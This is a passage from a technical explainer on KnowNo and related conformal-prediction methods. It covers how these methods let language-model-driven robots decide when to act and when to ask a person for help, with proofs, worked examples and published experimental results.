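The proof used only the ranks of the scores, so it doesn't depend on how good the scores are. Suppose we replaced every confidence score with a random number between 0 and 1. With the same N and ε as in the example, the correct option would still stay in the set with a probability of 18/21. Every wrong option would stay with the same probability, so a list of five would keep 4.3 options on average. If a model instead always gave the correct option a confidence of 1, its nonconformity scores would all be zero. The threshold would then be zero, and every prediction set would contain only the correct option.

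Real models lie between the two. The letter bias in GPT-3.5 was a mild case of the first, and it made KnowNo ask more often without lowering its success rate. Better scores make the sets smaller because they separate right options from wrong ones more clearly, but they cannot shrink the sets for ambiguous instructions, such as a request to use "the drawer" when there are two.

### When the sets are as small as possible

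Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, worked out which sets are smallest on average for a given failure rate. If p(y | x) is the true probability that option y is correct in context x, the best rule is to keep every option with

p(y | x) ≥ t

where t is a single cut-off for all contexts, chosen so that the sets miss the correct option at a rate of exactly ε. The theorem assumes that the probability of the correct option does not equal t in a sizeable share of cases. If it does, the rule may have to choose among the borderline options at random.

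The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Suppose a robot gets only two kinds of request, equally often, and the user accepts a failure rate of 15%. For request A, two options are correct with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For request B, there are three, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each option that the rule keeps adds the same amount to the average set size, namely 0.5, because its request comes up half the time. It adds half its own probability to coverage. The rule should therefore take the most probable options first, whichever request they belong to, until coverage reaches 85%:

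| Option kept | Coverage so far | Average set size so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (request A) | 45% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (request B) | 70% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 (request B) | 85% | 1.5 |

This is a cut-off of 0.3. Simple Set, the baseline that adds up scores until they exceed 1 − ε, would keep one option for request A and all three for request B, giving an average of two options and 95% coverage. So even with true probabilities, Simple Set would show people more options than they need to see. But it would cover at least 85% of cases for each kind of request, whereas the single cut-off covers only 80% for request B.

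KnowNo also uses a single cut-off, and Ren and colleagues conclude that its sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's confidence scores are true conditional probabilities. They suggest this may be a good approximation for large language models. This condition is much stronger than any the coverage guarantee needs, and the evidence on models' stated confidence gives reason to doubt the approximation.

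This condition can be relaxed somewhat. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) shows that only the order of the scores matters. If a model's scores were all too high but still ranked every option in every scenario as the true probabilities would, calibration would move the cut-off and the sets would be just as small. But the ranking has to hold across scenarios as well as within each one. A model that is underconfident on easy requests and overconfident on hard ones, as most of the models in Michael and colleagues' quiz tests were, may score a wrong option in a hard scenario above a right option in an easy one, and no single cut-off can correct for that.

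Minimising the average set size can leave some sets empty. In the bowl example the cut-off was 0.21, so if the model were as unsure as possible and gave each of five options 0.20, the set would be empty. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling an empty set with the best guess of an ordinary classifier, or lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty. The first remedy would be bad for a robot, because it would act without asking when the model was least sure. KnowNo would ask for help, because it acts without asking only when the set contains exactly one option.

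### Small sets and few questions

The theorem is about minimising the average number of options in a set, which is also how Ren and colleagues define minimal help. A person busy with other work may care more about how often the robot interrupts, and reducing interruptions can conflict with reducing the average set size.

Vovk and colleagues give an example with three options that are correct with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a failure rate of 20%. Suppose the options are places where a person might want a cup, and every request is like this. If the robot keeps the most probable options, it always has a set of two and so always asks. It could instead go ahead with the most probable place in a randomly chosen 40% of cases and ask about all three in the other 60%. It would then fail only when it goes ahead and is wrong, which also happens in 20% of cases (0.4 × 0.5).

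| | Keep the most probable options | Sometimes act on the top option |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of requests with a question | 100% | 60% |
| Average set size | 2 | 2.2 |

The second rule asks far fewer questions, although its sets are slightly larger on average. Its drawback is that on two in five requests, determined by luck, the robot acts on what amounts to a coin toss. Vovk and colleagues also object that rules of this type ignore differences among the lower-ranked options, even when those differences are large. The two goals can conflict only when there are at least three options, because with two, the same ranking can achieve both.

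Ren and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave for future work a version of conformal prediction that produces as many singletons as possible. KnowNo's theoretical claim to minimal help therefore covers the average length of the list a person sees across all scenarios, not how often the robot asks.

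## When the robot acts and when it asks

A robot using KnowNo acts without asking if the prediction set contains one option, and asks a person if it contains several. Ren and colleagues prove that a robot following this rule completes tasks at the rate the user chose, provided that the person answers correctly and the robot's movements succeed. They also tested the rule on three robots. Neither the proof nor the tests show how reliable the robot is when it acts without asking.

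### One option, several or none

The person sees only the options that passed the threshold, usually as a question. If the options are to put the peanut butter on the blue plate (for foods the person likes) or the green plate (for foods the person dislikes), the robot can ask whether the person likes peanut butter. For the kitchen robot, the language model wrote the question from the prediction set.

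When the robot asks for help, the person picks the correct option if it is in the prediction set and stops the robot if it is not. The robot acts without asking when the set contains only one option, unless that option is E, "an option not listed here", because then the person has to supply the action.

The robot also asks for help when the prediction set is empty. Under the rule as written, the person has nothing to pick and stops the robot, so the scenario counts as a failure. A practical robot could instead ask the person what to do, which can only raise the success rate.

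A set can be empty even when the model found good options. The five confidence scores add up to 1, so if the cut-off is above 0.5, at most one option can reach it. For example, if the cut-off is 0.6 and the model gives the top and bottom drawers 0.5 each, the set is empty even though both are plausible. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning an input unlike the training data, and a set with two labels as a sign of ambiguity. With KnowNo's scores, ambiguity can produce either an empty set or a set with two labels.

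Empty sets are rare when the user demands high coverage, because the cut-off is then low. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) compared several ways of building prediction sets for images and multiple-choice questions. At 95% coverage, the thresholding rule that KnowNo uses left fewer than 0.01% of the sets empty.

### From coverage to task success

Let C be the prediction set and y* the correct option. The proof makes two assumptions:

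1. The person picks y* if it is in the set, and otherwise stops the robot.
2. The robot succeeds whenever it carries out y*.

There are then five cases:

| Prediction set | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only y* | The robot carries it out | Success |
| y* and other options | The person picks y* | Success |
| One wrong option | The robot carries it out | Failure: wrong action |
| Several wrong options | The person stops the robot | Failure: no action |
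| Empty | The person stops the robot | Failure: no action |

The robot succeeds exactly when y* is in the set, so

P(success) = P(y* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − ε

With the stricter calibration that KnowNo uses, this holds for at least 99% of calibration sets.

All failures count equally in the proof, though their consequences differ. A robot that stops only delays the person, but a robot that acts on a prediction set whose only option is wrong may put the metal bowl in the microwave.

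Wrong answers from people lower the success rate by at most the help rate times the share of answers that are wrong. If a robot asks in two thirds of scenarios and one answer in twenty is wrong, the success rate falls by at most about three percentage points. The second assumption failed noticeably in the kitchen, so the success rates below count a plan as successful if the robot chose a correct action, whether or not it then carried it out.

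Some instructions have several acceptable options, as when a person asks for a cola and would take Coke or Pepsi. For these, Ren and colleagues calibrate with the score of the acceptable option in which the model is most confident. If this option falls below the cut-off, so do all the other acceptable ones, and the proof works as before. But if Coke and Pepsi both pass the cut-off, the robot still asks which one to bring, although either would do.

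### The simulated tabletop

The first test used a simulated robot arm and a table with three blocks and three bowls. Ren and colleagues calibrated separately for instructions with attribute ambiguity (such as "receptacle"), numeric ambiguity ("a few blocks") and spatial ambiguity ("next to the green bowl").

Each scenario had a single correct option. KnowNo and five baselines had 200 trials each for every type of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85% for the methods that accept one. Two of the baselines were Simple Set, which adds up uncalibrated scores, and Binary, which asks the model whether it is certain. The others were:

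- **Ensemble Set**, which works like Simple Set but scores each option by how often the model chooses it when the examples in the prompt vary.
- **Prompt Set**, which has the model write out the prediction set itself.
- **No Help**, which always acts on the option with the highest score.

KnowNo came closest to the target success rate overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not reach it consistently. The other three methods, which take no target, were further from it, and the gap grew as the instructions became more ambiguous. Prompt Set succeeded in only 35% of the spatial trials. With 200 trials, chance can move a measured success rate by about five percentage points either way, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

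Ren and colleagues then varied ε to compare how much help the methods needed for the same success rate. KnowNo needed less than Simple Set, and the difference grew with ambiguity, reaching 24% at some success levels. Binary did well at certain success levels, but the user cannot choose the level, and the person asked for help gets no list of options. Ensemble Set needed little help when the target success rate was lower, but it had to run the model 20 times for each decision.

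### The kitchen robot

The second robot drove around a real office kitchen with drawers, a microwave and bins for recycling, compost and landfill. Each scenario had three objects on the counter. Some instructions were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", and some left out which drawer to use. Others involved a possible hazard or required the model to work out what a pronoun referred to. For example, if the counter held an apple and a bottle of water and the person said "it is rotten", the robot had to throw away the apple.

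To compare help rates fairly, Ren and colleagues gave KnowNo a target of 85% and adjusted Simple Set until it had the same plan success in simulation. This took a nominal target of 76%. A user without such a simulation would not have known which number to enter. The published results were:

| Method and model | Target | Plan success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 85% | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
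| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 76% | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help, PaLM-2L | none | 62% | none | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

Ren and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5 test without the physical robot. In a later version of the paper, they added a variant of PaLM-2L that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The variant reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, with a plan success rate of 86%, but the help rate stayed at 67%. It mostly shortened sets of three or four options, and the robot still asks for help when more than one option remains.

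We can estimate from the table how often a question changed the outcome. In 100 scenarios, No Help would choose an acceptable plan in 62 and KnowNo in 87. When KnowNo acts alone, it carries out its top option, as No Help does, so the 25 extra successes must come from its 67 questions. For most of the other 42 questions, the top option was already acceptable or the set contained no acceptable option. Many of those questions were still reasonable, because a robot that guesses between two drawers will be right half the time by luck.

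The help rate also depends on the mix of instructions, and Ren and colleagues chose to include many ambiguous ones. A robot in a household that made clearer requests would ask fewer questions. The results also come from 2023 models. A newer model would probably ask less about rotten apples, but it would be no better at guessing which of two drawers the person means.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *AmbiK* that KnowNo's tasks are simply worded, take one step and involve only three or four objects. They wrote 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each paired with a clear version. They tested KnowNo and other methods on these tasks using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, and found that all the methods had difficulty.

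### The two-armed robot

The third robot had two arms, neither of which could reach the whole table. A person might ask it to pass the mango without saying which side of the table they were standing on, and the robot had to choose which arm to use. Ren and colleagues made every instruction ambiguous, so the robot was right to ask often. With a target success rate of 85%, its plans succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and it asked for help in 92%. In ten trials with the physical arms, it asked nine times and succeeded nine times.

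### How often an unassisted action can be wrong

The guarantee averages over all scenarios, including those in which a person chose the action, so a target of 85% does not ensure that the robot is right at least 85% of the time when it acts without asking.

Suppose a robot handles 300 requests with ε = 0.15 and acts alone on 100 of them. The guarantee allows 45 failures on average across all 300 requests. If the correct option is always in the set when the robot asks for help, all 45 failures can occur in the 100 unassisted actions, which would make 45% of those actions wrong.

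In general, a miss (a set without the correct option) can be a wrong singleton, an empty set or a larger set of wrong options. The error rate among singletons is therefore

P(wrong | singleton) = [P(miss) − P(empty) − P(miss with several options)] / P(singleton) ≤ ε / P(singleton)

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove an exact formula for the error rate among singletons when there are only two labels. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so if the overall error rate is exactly ε, the singleton error rate is (ε − P(empty)) / P(singleton). KnowNo has five options, so a set with more than one option can still miss the correct one, and the formula gives only an upper limit. Developers can estimate this limit by counting the singletons and empty sets in the robot's logs, without knowing which actions were correct.

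The table gives the simpler bound, ε / P(singleton), for KnowNo's tests with ε = 0.15, counting every scenario in which the robot asked no question as a singleton.

| Test | Help rate | Acts alone | Most unassisted actions that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, attribute | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| Tabletop, spatial | 69% | 31% | 48% |
| Tabletop, numeric | 79% | 21% | 71% |
| Kitchen, PaLM-2L | 67% | 33% | 45% |
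| Kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 86% | 14% | 100% |
| Two arms | 92% | 8% | 100% |

These are worst-case figures, because Ren and colleagues report success only over all scenarios, not separately for unassisted actions. The true figure for the two-armed robot may be much lower. The robot failed in 16% of scenarios but acted alone in only 8%, so at least half of its failures came after it had asked for help.

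Still, the limits are weak. In the kitchen, No Help, which never asks, chose a wrong plan in 38% of scenarios, and the guarantee alone does not rule out a higher error rate for KnowNo when it acts without help. A higher rate is unlikely because KnowNo acts alone when one option clearly outscores the rest, but that depends on the quality of the scores, not on the calibration.

A smaller ε does not necessarily help either. If the user lowers ε from 15% to 5% and the share of singletons falls from a third to a tenth, the limit on the share of unassisted actions that are wrong rises from 45% to 50%. A user who wants to limit wrong unassisted actions needs a method that controls them directly, as some systems for translating instructions into formulas do.

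### What a single remaining option means

A singleton means only one option reached the cut-off. The cut-off depends on the calibration scores and ε, so the same confidence scores can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.62 and the metal bowl 0.30, and the developers use the earlier made-up calibration set of 20 scenarios.

| Target failure rate | Cut-off | Options kept | Robot's behaviour |
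|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.21 | Both bowls | Asks |
| 25% | 0.42 | Plastic bowl | Acts |
| 50% | 0.70 | None | Asks |

All three rows have the same scene, instruction, model confidence and probability that the person means the plastic bowl. The singleton in the second row shows only that the model's confidence in one bowl met the threshold computed from the calibration set.

In one kitchen trial, a Sprite and a Coke were on the counter, and the person said "Put the soda in the drawer". The robot had two drawers to choose from, but KnowNo's set contained only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to mean that, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the single-option set to the model's bias towards the top drawer. The model works only from the text, so it would have been just as confident if the person had meant the middle drawer, and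 the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

Coverage can also differ considerably between sets of different sizes. Wang, Sun and Dobriban measured this for an image classifier with the same thresholding rule as KnowNo and a coverage target of 95%. Coverage in the worst size group was about 20 percentage points off target, so it must have been around 75%, since coverage cannot exceed 100%. The measure doesn't identify the group, so coverage may have been lowest for large sets rather than singletons.

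The problem remains even when several models agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice exam questions, and averaged the probabilities the models stated. They applied the same rule as KnowNo, acting when the prediction set contained one answer and otherwise passing the question to a person. In 586 cases, the models agreed on a wrong answer after debating. With a target failure rate of 5%, the rule sent 81.9% of these cases to a person, but in the other 106 or so, the set contained a single answer and the system would have acted on it.

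Simple cut-offs on the highest probability caught a share of the wrong agreements similar to conformal prediction's when tuned on the calibration data. Conformal prediction also provided the coverage guarantee and a list of candidate answers for the person to choose from.

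## Plans with several steps

Most household tasks take more than one decision. A robot clearing a table has to choose an object and a place for it, move it, look at the table again and choose the next one. The user cares whether the whole task succeeds, so the target failure rate ε has to apply to the whole plan. A threshold calibrated on single decisions doesn't guarantee that rate for the whole plan. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating each complete sequence of steps as one calibration example.

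### Why single steps make poor calibration data

Suppose a robot sorts three foods, putting those a person likes on a blue plate and those the person dislikes on a green plate. Its developers have labelled 400 of these tasks, which contain 1,200 steps. It would be a mistake to calibrate as if the steps were 1,200 separate scenarios.

But the steps are not exchangeable. The prompt at the third step lists what the robot did at the first two, so third steps differ systematically from first steps. Steps in the same task also share an instruction, and a vague one can lower the model's confidence at all three. The robot's actions also change later prompts. If it wrongly puts the cheese on the blue plate, the next prompt records this, and the model may infer that the person likes pizza too.

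A ten-step plan needs the correct action at every step. If a threshold covered the correct action in 95% of steps and the misses were independent, it would cover the whole plan only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured how pooling affects coverage for navigation models, which follow instructions such as "enter the second door" through simulated buildings by choosing one viewpoint after another. For the model DUET, using the same score as KnowNo, the pooled threshold covered the correct action in 85.4% of steps when the target was 90%, and in 60.8% when the target was 70%. Coverage fell short in 45 of the 54 combinations of dataset, model, score and target. Some of the shortfall may be due to testing in buildings that were not in the calibration data, rather than to pooling.

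### Splitting the failure rate over the steps

The simplest valid fix is to calibrate each step separately and give it an equal share of the allowed failure rate. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step (Boole's inequality), so a plan with T steps has at most an ε chance of a miss if each step has at most an ε/T chance. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used this rule for predictions over several future moments in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*.

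For a ten-step plan to reach 95% coverage overall, each step needs 99.5% coverage. A finite threshold then requires at least 199 labelled sequences, compared with 19 for a single decision at 95%. With 400 sequences, the threshold at each step would be the second-highest score, so it would depend on one or two very hard tasks.

The rule's excess coverage depends on how misses are distributed across tasks. Boole's inequality allows for the worst case, in which no two misses occur in the same task. If misses are independent, the excess is tiny, because ten steps at 99.5% each give 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, just above the guaranteed 95%. But if misses cluster in a few hard tasks, coverage is higher than it needs to be, and the robot asks for help more often than necessary.

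In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) predicted a simulated pedestrian's position at 20 moments over 2.5 seconds and found that errors clustered strongly. They wanted to cover the whole path 95% of the time. Splitting the failure rate across the 20 moments covered it 99.45% of the time on average, while calibrating a single score for the whole path covered it 95.58% of the time, with much smaller regions around each predicted position. In a robot that asks questions, the excess coverage from splitting would mean larger sets of options and more interruptions.

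### One score for a whole sequence

KnowNo's version of the single score works as follows:

1. For each of N tasks, the developers label the correct action at every step. The prompt at each step is the one that arises when the robot has acted correctly at all earlier steps.
2. They record the model's confidence in each correct action and keep the lowest value as the confidence of the whole sequence.
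3. The nonconformity score of the sequence is one minus this lowest confidence. They compute q̂ from the N scores with the usual rule.
4. In use, the robot applies this one threshold at every step.

Only the tasks now have to be exchangeable, and the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. Each data point takes more labelling, though. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples.

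Here is a made-up calibration set of nine three-step tasks:

| Task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest confidence | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
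| 7 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.70** |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With ε = 20%, the rank is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest score is 0.70, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.30 to stay in the set.

Pooling the 27 steps would have given a cut-off of 0.51, which would have excluded at least one correct action in four of the nine tasks. Splitting the failure rate across steps would have required a rate of 6.7% at each step. A rate that low requires at least 14 tasks, so with nine the robot would have had to keep every option.

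Now the robot gets an apple, some cheese and a waffle to sort, in that order:

| Food | Blue plate (likes) | Green plate (dislikes) | Options kept | Robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.86 | 0.09 | Blue | Acts |
| Cheese | 0.48 | 0.41 | Both | Asks, and the person says green |
| Waffle | 0.15 | 0.78 | Green | Acts |

The robot asks one question. Without help it would have put the cheese on the wrong plate.

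### Building the sets one step at a time

Calibration sets the cut-off using whole sequences, but the robot must act before it sees the later prompts. It can do so because applying the cut-off at each step gives exactly the same set of plans as applying it to whole sequences.

Take a fixed sequence of T prompts, and let fₜ(yₜ) be the model's confidence in action yₜ at step t. Let Cₜ be the set that the robot builds at that step. For any plan y = (y₁, …, y_T):

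y is in the sequence-level set
⇔ the lowest of f₁(y₁), …, f_T(y_T) is at least 1 − q̂
⇔ fₜ(yₜ) ≥ 1 − q̂ at every step t
⇔ yₜ is in Cₜ at every step t

The middle line holds because the lowest of several numbers reaches a cut-off exactly when all of them do. In the example, the sequence-level set contains two plans, blue–blue–green (lowest confidence 0.48) and blue–green–green (0.41). Combining the three step-by-step sets gives the same two plans.

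The product of the step confidences, a more obvious score, would not allow this. If the product had to be at least 0.3, an option with a confidence of 0.5 at the first step would qualify only if the later confidences multiplied to at least 0.6, which the robot cannot know yet.

Scoring a plan by its lowest step confidence weakens Ren and colleagues' claim that the robot asks for as little help as possible, which now holds only if the sequence scores are true conditional probabilities. Even if the model's confidence is accurate at every step, a plan's probability is the product of its step confidences rather than the lowest one. A plan with confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has a probability of about 0.22, and one with 0.5, 1 and 1 has a probability of 0.5, but the lowest-confidence score ranks the first plan higher.

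Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extend the construction to robot teams in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, and Sundarsingh and colleagues extend it to formulas that a model builds piece by piece.

### Why correct past actions are enough

Every calibration prompt follows a history of correct actions, but a robot in use can make mistakes and then receive prompts unlike any in the calibration set. This mismatch might seem to break the guarantee.

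Suppose first that the step-by-step sets contain the whole correct sequence. The robot's first prompt is the first prompt of that sequence, and the set contains the correct action. The robot either takes that action without help or asks, and the person picks it. The second prompt then also matches the correct sequence, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

Otherwise, there is a first step at which the correct action is missing. Up to that point the robot has followed the correct sequence. It then takes a wrong action, or the person stops it. Whatever prompts come later, the proof has already counted this task as a failure, so it needs no guarantee about them. A robot that recovered from its mistake would only do better than the proof requires. Hence

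P(success) ≥ P(correct action in the set at every step) ≥ 1 − ε

As with single decisions, the argument holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot's movements succeed. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong answers may cause a distribution shift, because the calibration sequences contain only correct decisions.

It also matters that the robot asks whenever more than one option remains. Feliren and colleagues tested a looser rule in which the navigator asked only if the set exceeded a chosen size, and otherwise took its preferred action. In simulation, the DUET navigator reached its destination 71.2% of the time without help and 91.1% when it asked about sets of more than eight actions. But the researchers had recorded the prediction sets on unassisted routes, and each answer changes what the navigator sees next. They therefore say that their coverage guarantee does not extend to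 assisted routes.

### Longer plans and larger sets

The lowest of ten confidences is usually lower than the lowest of three, so longer plans tend to lower the cut-off. If the steps are independent and equally hard, covering a whole T-step plan with probability 1 − ε requires covering each step with probability (1 − ε)^(1/T). The table shows the effect for ε = 15%. The cut-offs assume a made-up model whose confidence in the correct action falls below c in a fraction c² of steps, so it is below 0.5 in a quarter of steps and below 0.1 in one step in a hundred.

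| Steps in the plan | Coverage needed at each step | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 94.7% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.13 |
| 30 | 99.5% | 0.07 |

At a cut-off of 0.07, a wrong option with a confidence of 0.08 makes the robot ask even if the correct one has 0.90. The robot therefore asks more often at each step and has more steps at which to ask. The effect is weaker if the difficulty lies in the instruction and affects all steps alike. In the extreme case, where confidence is the same at every step, plan length makes no difference.

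Feliren and colleagues found that prediction sets were larger when they calibrated on one score per route, taken from its worst step, than when they pooled steps. In tests on new buildings with a 10% target failure rate, DUET's average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7, and another model's grew from 2.4 to 3.8. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the worst-step method's whole-route coverage averaged within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Their score also loosens the cut-off at steps where the model is unsure, so the worst-step rule may not account for all of the growth.

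One hard step can determine the score of a whole sequence, and the resulting cut-off applies to easy steps too. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by weighting each step's score, with weights fitted on separate data, before taking the worst one. Prediction errors usually grow with time, so later steps tend to get smaller weights and looser limits. The weighting suits forecasts at fixed times, but it is harder to apply to household tasks, where the third step of one task may have little in common with the third step of another.

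If a calibration set mixes short and long plans, the guarantee averages over both, and the long plans succeed less often. Suppose half of all tasks have one step and half have ten, with independent and equally hard steps. An overall success rate of 85% would then mean about 97% for the short tasks and 73% for the long ones. A user who mostly requests long tasks needs a calibration set with the same mix of lengths.

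### Several acceptable actions at each step

In the sorting task, three foods can go onto their plates in any order, so there are three acceptable first actions and six acceptable sequences. Ren and colleagues represent these sequences as a tree that branches at each step. To get one sequence for calibration, they choose the acceptable action in which the model is most confident at each step, then move to the prompt that follows it, until a single branch remains. The model's lowest confidence along that branch becomes the task's score.

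In use, the robot must follow the branch that the same rule would pick. When it acts alone on an acceptable option, it is automatically on that branch, because any acceptable option with higher confidence would also be in the set. When several acceptable options remain, the person chooses, so KnowNo lists the options in order of confidence and the person must pick the highest-ranked acceptable one. A plain question such as "Do you like peanut butter?" does not show this ranking.

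Choosing a different acceptable option takes the robot onto a branch that the calibration did not cover, although the choice is not a mistake and the task may still succeed. Suppose the cut-off is 0.30 and the model gives 0.50 to moving the apple first and 0.35 to moving the donut first, both onto the right plates. After the apple, the best acceptable actions score 0.60 and 0.55, so that branch is covered. After the donut, the best acceptable action might score only 0.25. If a person then picked the donut because it is closer, the robot would reach a step where the set contains no acceptable action. The guarantee does not limit how often this happens. The problem cannot arise in a single-step task, because any acceptable choice completes the task.

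### The food-sorting experiment

Ren and colleagues tested the method with a real robot arm and 28 toy foods. Each trial had three foods on the table, either two that a simulated person liked and one they disliked, or the reverse. The person mostly preferred healthy food, but the prompt gave their preferences for only ten items, including corn and pears (liked) and pretzels and peaches (disliked). The model had to guess the other preferences from the pattern, which was less obvious because peaches were an exception.

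They calibrated on 400 scenarios with a target success rate of 75%. As in the kitchen, they adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's plan success in simulation, which required a nominal target of 58%. They ran 50 trials of each method on the real arm.

| Method | Nominal target | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
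| Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | none | 41% | 38% | none | 0% | 0% |

Task success is slightly lower than plan success because the arm failed to pick up a food item once with KnowNo and twice with Simple Set. Simple Set asked for help in 87% of steps when Ren and colleagues set its nominal target to 75%.

The plan success rate of 76% is close to the target, but with 50 trials, chance alone can move it by about 12 percentage points either way. The number of trials with help differs by only four between the methods. The drop in steps with help, from 72% to 58%, is better evidence that calibration reduces the number of questions, because it is based on about 150 steps for each method.

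The result for No Help shows how errors compound. A planner that chose correctly at 74% of steps, independently each time, would complete about 41% of three-step tasks. Similarly, a robot that asked for help at 58% of steps, independently each time, would ask at least once in about 93% of three-step tasks, close to the 92% that Ren and colleagues observed.

A person therefore had to be available in nearly every trial and answered about 1.7 questions per task. If one answer in twenty were wrong, the success rate could fall by up to nine percentage points.

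## Reducing unnecessary questions

Better confidence scores let the robot act alone more often at the same target failure rate ε, without changing the guaranteed success rate. KnowNo's kitchen robot sometimes asked about instructions that a person would have found clear.

### Learning from explained examples

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, change what the model reads before it scores the options. They start by building a knowledge base from 400 tasks for which people have provided the valid options:

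1. The model proposes options for a task.
2. It then sees which options are valid and writes an explanation of why.
3. The program stores the explanation along with a vector that represents the meaning of the instruction.

For each new instruction, the program finds the three closest stored instructions and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model reasons about the new task in the same style and then scores the lettered options as in KnowNo. Earlier retrieval methods had the model write explanations without knowing the answer, and Liang and colleagues found that those explanations were often misleading.

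The calibration tasks must not be in the knowledge base. Otherwise the model would retrieve the explanation of the task it was scoring, and its confidence in the correct option would be unusually high. The threshold q̂ would then be too low for new tasks.

Liang and colleagues also measure two kinds of error that the success rate and help rate don't capture. The over-ask rate is the share of clear tasks in which the robot is uncertain. The over-step rate is the share of its unassisted decisions that are wrong or overconfident. The table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, some of them hazardous, with a target success rate of 85% for the two conformal methods.

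| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-step rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Set matches the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

The explanations removed most of the questions about clear tasks. The over-step rate also roughly indicates how often KnowNo is wrong when it acts alone. With a help rate of 77.5%, the coverage guarantee would allow errors in up to 67% of unassisted actions, and the measured over-step rate was about half that. The true error rate may be lower, because the over-step rate seems to include some lucky guesses. For one baseline in another test, it works out to 39 over-steps per 100 tasks, although only 28.5 of those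 tasks failed.

Unsafe actions occurred in two, three and one of the 200 tasks, too few to rank the methods. The difference was clearer in a separate test on safety-critical tasks, where 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% for direct answers with introspective planning.

In the direct version, the model lists the options it considers valid, and this did better than conformal prediction on almost every measure. One likely reason is that conformal prediction uses the same cut-off for clear and ambiguous tasks. If a request has three equally good readings, the letter for each can have a probability of only about a third. The cut-off has to be below that to keep the intended reading, so in a clear task a stray option with a score of 0.3 may trigger a question. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on complete sets of valid options instead, but the prediction sets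 were too conservative to be an improvement.

However, direct answers have no setting for ε, and their success rate can drop without warning. Prompt Set, which also answers directly but without retrieved explanations, succeeded in 82.5% of the mixed tasks but only 55% of the safety-critical ones, where KnowNo still reached 83%.

### Checking whether an action is possible

A language model may give a high score to an action that the robot cannot or should not carry out. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, correct for this by multiplying the model's confidence in each option y by a feasibility score:

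score(y) = confidence(y) × feasibility(y)

In the simplest version, the feasibility score is 1 if every object the option mentions is on the list of objects in the scene, and 0 otherwise. This removes options with invented objects. In another version, the score is the probability the language model gives to "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene.

Suppose the model gives the metal bowl 0.46 and the plastic bowl 0.44, with feasibility scores of 0.05 and 0.95. Multiplying each bowl's two scores gives 0.02 and 0.42. With a cut-off of 0.2, only the plastic bowl stays, so the robot doesn't need to ask. If the choice were between two equally usable drawers, the feasibility scores would be the same and the robot would still ask.

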